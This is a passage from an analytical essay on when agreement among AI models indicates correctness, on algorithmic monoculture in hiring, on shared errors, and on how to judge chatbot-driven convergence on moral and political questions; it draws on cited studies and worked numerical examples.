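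Models that agree because they learned from the same source can still be correct. Most of what a good encyclopedia contains is true, and so is most of what models learn from it. But their agreement adds little to the evidence the source already provided. Suppose an encyclopedia is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, and each model reports its answer correctly 90% of the time, with mistakes that are independent of the other models' mistakes. One model's answer is then right 86% of the time. When two models agree, their answer is right 94% of the time, because they are unlikely to have both misreported the encyclopedia. Agreement from a third model raises this only to 94.9%, and adding more models can never raise it above 95%, because agreement helps rule out mistakes in reporting the encyclopedia but not errors in the encyclopedia itself. By comparison, two independent judges who are each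 right 86% of the time would be right 97% of the time when they agreed.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across different models can identify correct solutions better than a process reward model, a program trained to score each step of a model's reasoning. Agreement across models is informative because their wrong answers tend to differ. Repeated answers from one model can be less accurate as a group than answers from different models, but their level of agreement is a better guide to which ones to trust. Agreement cannot reveal cases where every model gives the same wrong answer. The paper calls the rate of such cases the shared-error floor.

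In specialised fields, models may often agree on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison understates the value of voting a little, because a user may not know in advance which model is best. But it shows that a majority vote among 15 models can be less accurate than one good model.

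At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the models collectively "know" the answer. That inference is weak because, if every question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of them.

A confident wrong consensus requires most of the errors to be the same wrong answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if no single wrong answer makes up more than $1/L$ of a model's wrong answers to a question, then any answer that makes up more than $1/L$ of all its answers must be right. For example, if no wrong answer makes up more than half of the errors, an answer given 60% of the time must be right.

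In practice, errors were much more concentrated than that. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median value of $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which puts the threshold between 67% and 75% agreement. Even this threshold gives no guarantee for individual questions, because the errors on half of them were more concentrated than the median.

A model's repeated answers sometimes agree on a wrong answer because the model has a stable tendency to give it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguished this tendency from any further link between the answers. For the open-weight models it tested, simple null models accounted for essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers. This helps explain the agreement, but it doesn't solve the problem for users. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples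 only makes the wrong majority more stable.

### Testing the agreement

The most direct check is to collect questions whose answers people later verified and count how often the models were right when they agreed. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) does something similar with radiology questions. For each question, it records the share of models that chose the most popular answer and the share that chose the correct one. The two shares are equal if the most popular answer is correct. The study identifies questions on which a large majority agreed but fewer than 40% of the models were right.

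This check needs a reasonable number of cases. If models agree on 30 questions and all 30 answers prove correct, their true error rate when they agree could still be nearly 10%. The questions should also resemble the ones that matter, since answers that are easy to verify may be easier to get right. If the answers were already known before the models' training ended, the models may have memorised them.

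Verified answers can also show when to trust a minority. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) used a few thousand labelled examples to train a program that combines three small models' answers. The program could learn that strong agreement is a good sign for common-sense questions but a weaker one for specialised facts, where sometimes only one model is right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used a small trusted set to choose between a plain majority vote and methods that discount agreement among judges with correlated errors.

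Another check is whether the models make the same errors, which high agreement on correct answers can hide. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, about 1 in 240 of the answers they agree on is wrong. If each model repeats half of the other's errors, 1 in 18 is wrong. The second pair agrees more often, on 90% of questions rather than 81%, but each agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

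Agreement is also better evidence of truth when it survives a change of data or method. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* rewords each question without changing its meaning. An answer that changes probably depended on the wording, but a misconception could survive any number of rewordings. A better test is to check the answer with a method that doesn't rely on the same text. Ten chatbots that give the same length for the border between Switzerland and Italy may all have learned it from one encyclopedia. A program that measures the border from map data could also be wrong, but it would be unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

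## Can a more accurate common method still leave the group worse off?

If every farmer in a region plants the most productive variety of wheat, the harvest will be larger in most years, but one disease could destroy all of it. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm instead of their own judgment, seems to carry the same risk. An algorithm that is more accurate than the people it replaces should improve decisions on average but occasionally fail for everyone at once.

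But a group can also be worse off when nothing unusual happens. Its members might discard independent information, all reject the same people, or stop trying options that could prove better.

### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm can either rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking. The firms' own rankings are equally accurate and independent of each other. The algorithm is more accurate, but firms that use it get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes its top-ranked candidate, and the second takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

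An invented example shows what can go wrong. Ann is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 5 and Cal is worth 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. Here, each wrong pair divides the probability of a firm's own ranking by 2 and that of the algorithm's ranking by 2.2. A firm's own ranking then puts Ann first 57% of the time, compared with 60% for the algorithm's. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

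| | The other firm makes its own ranking | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm makes its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 6.19, less than the 6.21 they would have had if both had kept their own rankings. Neither can fix this alone, because a firm that goes back to its own ranking while the other keeps the algorithm gets only 6.14.

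The loss comes from the second hire. The algorithm raises the average value of the first person hired from 7.14 to 7.39, but it lowers the average value of the second from 5.27 to 5.00 because the second firm has to take the runner-up from the same ranking. If that ranking wrongly puts Ann last, neither firm hires her, whereas firms with separate rankings would both have to pass her over independently. Both firms miss her 11.6% of the time with their own rankings and 12.4% with the algorithm, even though the algorithm ranks her more accurately.

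Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result under two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. A committee making a second appointment would then do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh than to appoint its runner-up. The second is that a firm hiring after its rival is better off when the rival chose less accurately, since a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. When both conditions hold, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm, higher than that of the firms' own rankings, at which both firms adopt it and their hires get worse. The result resembles Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

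The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't show that it is common. In the example, it happens only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, the algorithm makes both firms better off, and below it, at least one firm has reason to keep ranking for itself some of the time. The losses are also small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, the hires are worth about 4% less than without the algorithm. In another, with three firms, the value per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

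The conditions for harm don't always hold. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model of rankings, using the same ranking as a rival does no harm, so a firm should use the most accurate one it can find. In one simulated case with 15 candidates, a firm would do better to share its rival's ranking than to use an equally accurate one of its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that small losses from a shared algorithm could persist because nobody would notice them. Even if a firm can tell that the algorithm beats its own judgment, it doesn't know which candidates the two firms would have found without it.

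### One algorithm built from many

Manish Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The paper compares monoculture with polyculture, in which different decision-makers use different algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan accept that polyculture can bring more information to a decision, but doubt that the advantage is large in practice.

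Separate judgments are rarely independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Algorithms from different companies learn from overlapping data and process the same résumés.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage. If every firm relies on one algorithm, a firm that finds new information can hire the good people the others have missed. They extend an earlier theorem to show that, when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable total. They call the possible loss modest and say it should usually be much smaller than half, though losing half would be a lot.

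Their most interesting reply is that a single algorithm can combine many others, which they call an ensemble monoculture. Someone collects the estimates that different algorithms would have given, averages them, and gives every firm the result. All the firms then use the same ranking without losing any independent information.

To test this, they simulated a market with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Under polyculture, each firm saw every candidate's value with its own random error, which had a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture, all the firms saw one estimate with an error of the same size. Under ensemble monoculture, all the firms saw the average of the firms' separate estimates. With 25 firms, averaging would cut the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1.

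Firms using the ensemble hired the best people on average, with polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture somewhat worse. The order was the same whether the firms hired one after another or all at once. Polyculture and the ensemble have the same information, but a firm under polyculture uses only its own estimate for each decision, while a firm with the ensemble uses every firm's estimate.

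The simulation favours polyculture because the firms' errors are fully independent and the ordinary shared algorithm is no more accurate than any firm's own. The harm still appears in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, even though the shared algorithm there is more accurate than the firms' own rankings.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build such an ensemble in practice. One company's algorithm might use a personality test and another's might use social media posts, and collecting both may not be worth a central designer's effort for a small gain. If the separate judgments come from hiring managers, the designer would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of the algorithm. If they're right, the realistic choice is between varied algorithms and one ordinary algorithm. The ordinary algorithm then has to be clearly more accurate than what it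 replaces, because a slight advantage may not make up for the lost information.

### Rejected by everyone

A common method can also concentrate its mistakes on the same people. Outcome homogenization is the name that Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, give to this pattern, in which some individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it with a ratio:

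$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_k}$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the failure rates of the $k$ systems. If two systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, we would expect 10% × 10%, or 1%, to be wrongly rejected by both by chance. If 5% are wrongly rejected by both, the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 means that the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. A ratio above 1 may partly reflect cases that are hard for every system.

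Bommasani and colleagues divide the rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected by chance. They do this to avoid overlooking very accurate systems, which might fail few people overall but always fail the same ones. However, the ratio is a poor guide to the amount of harm. If two systems each wrongly reject 40% of applicants, and both reject the same 30%, the ratio is only 1.9. Yet they shut out six times as many people as a pair with a ratio of 5 that shuts out 5% of applicants.

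They then tested whether systems built from the same parts produce more of this overlap. In one experiment, they trained several simple models either on the same records or on separate records from the same source. They used 1,000 German credit records, US census data on 3.6 million people, and a third dataset. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, but their error rates were almost identical, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. There were exceptions, partly because very few people were failed by every model, which makes the ratio unstable.

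The overlap was consistently greater for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1. An audit that compares average results by race could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. They expected models built on CLIP to share more failures than models trained from scratch, but the models trained from scratch shared the most. They suspect that those models learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP had also learned from a much larger collection of images. For both images and text, training only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged pretrained model led to more shared failures than retraining the whole model.

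These experiments are quite different from the hiring example that motivates them. The census models predicted three different things about a person: employment, income and health insurance. Any wrong prediction counted as a "failure", even one that might have helped the person. The results are decent evidence that shared training data can make errors overlap, but they don't show how often several employers wrongly reject the same applicant.

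### Why the repetition matters

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022), by a philosopher and a legal scholar, concludes that a single arbitrary rejection usually doesn't wrong anyone. Suppose an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. This is a bad way to find good workers, but it mainly harms the employer. An applicant who objects would have to claim that employers owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why they would. Rejecting people because of their race is wrong for a different reason, and would be wrong even if it were profitable.

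Creel and Hellman's view changes when the same arbitrary rule applies everywhere. An algorithm can pick up an accidental pattern in its training data. For example, if the few Williams College graduates in the data happened to be poor employees, the algorithm might mark down every later applicant from Williams. This does little damage if one employer uses the rule, but if most do, a qualified graduate may be unable to find work. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from so much of an important part of life needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. When the exclusion is this broad, even serving the employers' interests may not be enough to justify a rule.

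This can happen even when employers buy different products. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that medical algorithms had learned mostly from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York, where the data were available. Developers who use the same few datasets may produce algorithms with the same quirks. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, traces part of the problem to choices developers make by convention, such as using a popular type of model without checking whether it suits the task.

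Bommasani and colleagues take a related concern from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. People should be able to deal with one another as equals, and someone who can't get work, credit or education anywhere can't take part in society on equal terms. On this view, the harm has a threshold, so rejection by everyone is a serious injustice even though a single rejection may not be an injustice. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some people can justifiably be rejected everywhere, such as someone who wants to practise law but hasn't passed the bar exam.

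Creel and Hellman's remedy is to add randomness. Several algorithms are often about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Suppose one wrongly rejects Alice and an equally accurate one wrongly rejects Juan. If ten employers all use the second, all ten reject Juan. If each employer picks one of the two at random, the chance that all ten reject Juan is 1 in 1,024, and the same is true for Alice. The total number of mistakes stays the same, and no employer loses accuracy.

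### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan reply that all this overlooks the fixed number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and every job is filled, ten people will be without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though a common algorithm changes which ten.

When vacancies are fixed, firms that all rank the same person first can't all hire that person. Most have to go further down the list, so someone one firm rejects as the runner-up may well be the next firm's choice. Polyculture can seem to get more people hired if we picture each firm hiring everyone who scores above a fixed mark, since each person has more chances to score well somewhere. But more people would find work in that case only because the firms would be offering more jobs.

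A common algorithm could still shut out a whole racial group, which seems less likely if 90 different algorithms would all have to be biased in the same way. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can be jobless under polyculture even if no algorithm ranks them near the bottom. For example, if each firm hires one person and has a different favourite, someone every firm ranks second gets no job. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, a common algorithm is more likely than polyculture to exclude a group completely. If none of them is that biased, polyculture is more likely to, because a common algorithm can't. They don't think either assumption is obviously more realistic. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined results of many.

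Hedden and Raghavan's reply is convincing about how many people are without work at one time, as long as the number of jobs is fixed. It is less convincing about the same people being excluded year after year. They say that any decent algorithm will respond to recent work and new qualifications, so its ranking will change. They also give a case in which polyculture keeps excluding the same person and a shared algorithm would not. One firm ranks three people A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, and B is jobless again. But Creel and Hellman were partly concerned about algorithms that rely on accidental patterns, and those patterns may involve something that never changes, such as where a person went to college.

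The fixed number of jobs also affects the case for randomness, because giving Juan a better chance means giving someone else a worse one. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this, since better candidates have stronger claims to a job. Their objection is reasonable against a lottery among all applicants, but weaker against Creel and Hellman's proposal, which randomises only among algorithms that are about equally good. If Alice and Juan are equally qualified, neither has a stronger claim, and giving both a chance seems fairer than always rejecting the same one.

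Many decisions don't involve a fixed number of places. Suppose two insurers will cover anyone they consider an acceptable risk, and each wrongly turns away 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of applicants are wrongly turned away by both. If they use the same algorithm, 10% are. The common algorithm changes how many people are excluded as well as who is excluded. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this can happen where opportunities aren't exclusive, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later research. They treat lending as similar to hiring because lenders have roughly a fixed amount of money. That comparison seems more doubtful, because a lender who finds more good borrowers can often raise more money to lend.

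### Giving up too early

A common method can also keep people from discovering a better one. Suppose the standard treatment for an illness cures half of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows the new treatment's cure rate yet. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on five patients and will abandon it if it cures fewer than half of the patients they know about.

If the doctors see only their own results, each has a 32% chance of being unlucky and giving up on the new treatment. About three of them probably will, but the chance that all ten do is roughly 1 in 100,000. If they pool their 50 results before deciding, the chance of being misled falls to about 6%. But if they are misled, all ten stop using the treatment, so no further results arrive to correct the mistake. In the group that didn't share, about seven doctors are still collecting evidence that could later persuade the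 other three.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in a 2010 paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. In his computer model, scientists repeatedly use whichever of two methods looks better to them, judging by their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. When everyone saw everyone's results, communities settled on a method quickly, but they settled on the worse one more often than when each scientist saw only a few colleagues' results. One of Zollman's examples is the long neglect of the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers.

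The diversity has to be transient. A community that never agrees also fails, because some members keep using the worse method. Zollman found that strong initial opinions could have the same effect as limited communication, by keeping scientists from abandoning a method too soon. Combining the two worked badly because the scientists stayed divided for too long.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, that the benefit of limiting communication appears only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and only a small difference between the methods. Otherwise, sharing everything is about as reliable and much faster. If each of the doctors had treated 50 patients instead of five, the pooled results would have misled them less than once in 100,000 times, so there would be hardly any reason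 not to share. Zollman's result is therefore a poor argument for restricting communication in general. It matters most where evidence is scarce and a mistaken decision stops more from being collected.

Some algorithms work under those conditions. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may rank it lower, so nobody sees it. Hedden and Raghavan think this is perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their basic model, people choose one at a time between two options, picking the one with the better record so far. Under monoculture, they all see the same record. Under polyculture, they are divided into groups that each see only their own record, plus a few initial results shared with everyone. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the combined results are more likely to point to the wrong option under monoculture. In simulations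 with 1,000 people, dividing them into more groups reduced the failures further.

They also give reasons why the problem may be milder in practice. Search engines and streaming services already show some results that don't look best, to learn about them. Some exploration also happens without being designed, because people have different tastes and some ignore recommendations. An algorithm can also be designed to favour options with little data. Hedden and Raghavan describe a study of hiring data from a large company in which such an algorithm selected a more demographically varied group than algorithms that ranked people only by estimated quality. But a firm that wants the best person today has little reason to take a risk so that other firms can learn from it.

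Hiring forces some exploration because no two firms can employ the same person. To test whether this exploration was enough, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Firms in a polyculture still hired better people overall than firms in an ordinary monoculture, and an outside observer with all the results would have misjudged fewer candidates at the end. An ensemble that started with all the firms' information hired better people than either, and it left about as few candidates misjudged as polyculture did. The simulation favored all the arrangements by assuming that every firm learned how well every other firm's employees had performed.

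### Go players and scientists

The models describe what could happen when people adopt a powerful common tool. Two large studies of actual adoption seem to reach opposite conclusions.

In 2016 and 2017, computer programs became stronger than any human player at the board game Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choices. According to Scientific American, the quality of human decisions had been roughly level for 66 years and began to rise after the programs' victories. Players' games also began to diverge from all previously recorded games at an earlier point. Before the programs' victories,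 new moves had on average been worse than familiar ones.

More new moves don't necessarily mean more varied play. A move counts as new if nobody has played it before, so players who all study with the same programs could keep finding new moves and still play more like one another than their predecessors did. They can't simply be memorising one opening, because it would stop counting as new after its first appearance. But a program can suggest a new reply to every new position, and the players may all be learning to reply as it does.

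The timing suggests that the programs were responsible, since it would be a big coincidence if something else had ended 66 years of little change at that moment. But there was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Shin and colleagues are more cautious in their text than in their title, writing only that AI "may have improved" human decisions and that the improvement "was associated with" novelty. The quality scores also come from a program, so players who imitate programs would score well partly for that reason. This is a smaller problem in Go than in most fields, because the programs do win games.

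Qianyue Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the scientists engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards established areas with plenty of data.

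As with the two firms, each scientist seems to gain from a tool that leaves the group worse off. But the evidence is only suggestive. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already have had more funding, larger teams or more ambition, which would explain some of their extra papers and citations. AI methods also need data, so they may be more common on topics that were already crowded. In that case, research that used AI would cover a narrower range even if AI had changed nobody's choice of topic. Most of the period studied was also before chatbots, so "AI" here includes many older kinds of machine learning that have little in common with them.

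Even if AI did cause the narrowing, science as a whole might not have narrowed, because the extra papers AI makes possible could cover topics nobody would otherwise have reached. Researchers would get a better estimate of AI's effect by following scientists before and after they first used it and comparing them with similar colleagues who never did.

The two results could both be right. Go programs improve largely by playing against themselves, so they tried moves that people had dismissed, and players could then test those moves in games. By contrast, a research tool that learns from existing data is more useful on topics where plenty of data already exists, and it may take years to find out whether a neglected topic was worth studying.

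## How should convergence on moral and political questions be judged?

A professional Go player can test a new move by seeing whether it wins games, but nobody can test a view on assisted dying that way. Suppose 55 of the 100 people in a village think it should be legal. A year later, after most of them have talked it over with the same chatbot, 95 think so. Both sides of the debate can accept these figures, but a supporter of assisted dying will say that the number of people who are wrong has fallen from 45 to 5, while an opponent will say that it has risen from 55 to 95.

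In arithmetic and code, researchers can check each answer, so they can tell whether convergence has removed errors or good answers. Calling moral convergence benign because it reaches the correct answer assumes that a correct answer exists and that we can recognise it, and people often dispute both. Researchers who judged correctness by their own moral convictions would call convergence benign whenever it favoured their side.

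Moral convergence can still be assessed before anyone has settled who is right, and several philosophers have suggested what to look for.

### Dissent, explanation and fault

John Stuart Mill, the best-known defender of dissent, welcomed agreement on true doctrines. In *On Liberty* (1859), he expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved. But he objected to silencing the opposition. A silenced opinion may be right, and anyone who rules this out is claiming to be infallible. More often, he thought, each side has part of the truth. Even when the accepted opinion is completely right, people who never have to defend it come to hold it as a prejudice and gradually lose their grasp of what it means.

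That last argument applies even to the best kind of convergence, so Mill wanted teachers to find a substitute for the missing opponents. In the village, his view suggests checking whether the five remaining opponents can speak freely and whether the other 95 know the best case against their position. A chatbot could help by arguing the other side. Mill would probably have considered this second best, because he thought people should hear arguments from those who believe them.

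John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free societies will always contain reasonable people who disagree about religion, morality and how to live. They disagree because the evidence is complex, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their experiences shape their judgment. He thought a society could keep everyone to a single outlook only by using state power oppressively. A chatbot can't punish dissenters, so this argument doesn't carry over directly to the village. But if reasonable people normally disagree about such questions, 95% agreement after one year needs an explanation.

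Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus," in which people with different outlooks support the same basic political principles for their own reasons. In a brief to the US Supreme Court, published in 1997, he and five other philosophers argued that dying patients have a right to decide about assisted suicide for themselves because the state shouldn't impose one view of life and death. Someone could accept that argument and still think assisted suicide is wrong. So people might converge on what the law should be while still disagreeing about whether assisted suicide is wrong, and a survey about the law alone would miss that disagreement.

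Models can also reach similar results from different values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined how models make decisions for different organisations. In one domain, models that were about equally accurate differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's values.

Bernard Williams thought why people agree matters more than whether they do. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that scientists might converge on an answer because that is how things are. He accepted that people might also converge on an ethical outlook, but he didn't think it would be because how things are had guided them there. He did allow for some ethical knowledge. People who share a concept such as cruelty, which both describes an act and condemns it, can know that a particular act was cruel, but their agreement doesn't show that everyone ought to use the concept.

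On Williams's view, the villagers' agreement need not be bad, but it isn't evidence that they have discovered a moral fact. The case for a moral discovery is even weaker if they got their opinions from a model. Dhingra reviews evidence that models' values resemble those of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies, and attributes the resemblance partly to skewed training data. Such data would explain the resemblance equally well whether the values were right or wrong.

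Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, have the strongest reason to welcome agreement. If slavery is wrong in this sense, the disappearance of its defenders removed an error that had ruined millions of lives, and nobody should regret the lost diversity of opinion. Some realists also treat convergence as evidence. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that many societies have moved towards liberal values over the centuries, for example by abolishing slavery and giving women the vote. He thought the best explanation was a growing recognition of moral truths. Critics can instead attribute the shift to trade, conquest and the prestige of rich countries.

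Even a moral realist who accepts Huemer's argument should give little weight to the villagers' agreement. They all consulted the same chatbot, so they are more likely to share a bias than societies with separate histories are.

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright proposed a test he called cognitive command. A subject passes if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it must involve a cognitive fault, such as missing information, bad reasoning or prejudice, unless the question is vague. If two people count the chairs in a room and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a joke is funny, both may have heard it properly and be thinking clearly.

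If moral questions are like counting chairs, a fall in disagreement means either that people have corrected faults or that more of them now share the same one. If moral questions are like jokes, the 40 villagers who changed their minds may have had nothing to correct, and the village may have lost a legitimate difference. The test of whether disagreement has to involve a fault is hard to apply here, because prejudice counts as a fault and each side in a moral dispute tends to see prejudice in the other. The test also applies to whole subjects, and a particular moral dispute may involve many faults even if moral disagreement in general doesn't have to involve any. It therefore makes sense to look at moral questions one at a time.

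### How much is already settled?

Suppose 30 of the village's 45 opponents believed that the proposed law would let doctors act without the patient's consent, although the bill forbids it. Correcting this factual error is benign on any of the views above, even though the dispute is moral.

The correction might also explain part of the change in opinion. To find out how much, a researcher could take two random groups from similar villages, give one the text of the bill and let the other talk to the chatbot. If support rose from 55% to 75% in the first group and to 95% in the second, the corrected fact would account for about half of the second group's rise. The rest could come from good arguments or from deference to the chatbot. A third group could talk to a chatbot that argued against the bill. If it moved people as far in the opposite direction, the original shift would mostly come from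 the chatbot's power to persuade.

Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture people for fun. A model that defended such torture in one reply out of twenty would give more varied answers, but it would be a worse model. Wide agreement alone doesn't settle a moral question, since most people in some societies once accepted slavery. The prohibition on torture for fun is better justified because people who have the facts, are free to object, and start from very different moral outlooks still agree with it.

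Contested trade-offs are the hardest cases. People can agree on how many lives a car's safety features would save and what they would cost, and agree that both lives and affordable cars matter, but still disagree about how much a carmaker should spend on safety. More facts may not resolve this. If everyone settles on the same figure, we can't explain the agreement by a corrected error or a shared prohibition, so this kind of convergence gives the most reason to suspect that legitimate differences have disappeared.

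### What twenty-six models consider reasonable

The law often leaves such trade-offs open by requiring people to act "reasonably". Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared people's and models' judgments on 25 such questions, each calling for a number. About half of the 500 people they recruited online gave the amount they considered legally reasonable, and the others gave the amount they considered ideal. Twenty-six models, released in 2024 or 2025 by six developers, each gave the reasonable amount twenty times per question.

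The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but some of the medians were far apart.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
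| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were more alike. Nearly every model answer gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also suspect that the models' answers favour governments and companies, though they didn't design the questions to test this.

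The landlord answer may be more benign than it looks. California law, for example, presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice, so the models may have learned a common legal rule that many participants didn't know. Some of the variety in the human answers was probably guesswork, because participants took less than seven minutes on average to answer 25 questions and a short questionnaire about themselves, or about 16 seconds per question. A legal rule may also explain the 90 days for immigrants, since US law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. But the legal limit may not be what people consider reasonable, and a legal rule is unlikely to explain the low figure for car safety.

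The detention question also shows that varied answers can be unrepresentative. The models' answers varied much more than the people's, with a median distance from the middle answer of 60 days compared with 8. Yet a randomly chosen model answer was longer than a randomly chosen person's about 94% of the time. The study lists this median distance for 22 questions, and the models varied less than the people on 13, more on five and equally on four.

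Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of participants who were white, male, older or more educated, by at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The groups themselves differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions.

### Three targets for a model

If models shouldn't all give the same figure for a contested trade-off, developers need some idea of what the models should do instead. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible targets, and Lake and colleagues borrowed their terms from two of them.

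Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, in one reply or across several. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers can add restrictions, for example to exclude dangerous answers.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the share of the population that gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving it, the target is

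$$Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every answer } y$$

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective on request, such as a religious tradition or a school of moral philosophy.

A system can meet one target and miss the others. Suppose there are three reasonable views on a question, held by 60%, 30% and 10% of the population.

| System | Range of views in each reply | Population's distribution | Chosen view on request |
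|---|---|---|---|
| Always sets out all three views | Yes | No | No |
| Gives one view at random, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Gives the most common view unless the user asks for another | No | No | Yes |

Two replies from the system that picks a view at random will differ 54% of the time, while replies from the system that always sets out all three views will all be alike. A measure of variety between replies would therefore give the second system a lower score, even though it tells each reader about more views. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard post-training reduces distributional pluralism. Lake and colleagues' results suggest that some of that reduction may occur because models have started presenting both sides.

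All three targets require a difficult choice. Presenting the range of reasonable views requires deciding which views are reasonable, and a generous definition can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that models are bad at this. Making a model steerable requires deciding which perspectives to allow, and steering it with a crude label such as a nationality can produce a stereotype. Matching a population requires choosing one, and it isn't clear whose opinions a chatbot with users worldwide should match.

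Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a correct answer creates a further problem because widespread agreement can make an answer correct. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. Under the second condition, if chatbots persuaded nearly everyone to support assisted dying, support would change from a reasonable answer into the correct one, and the convergence the chatbots had caused would seem benign.

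### Matching a survey

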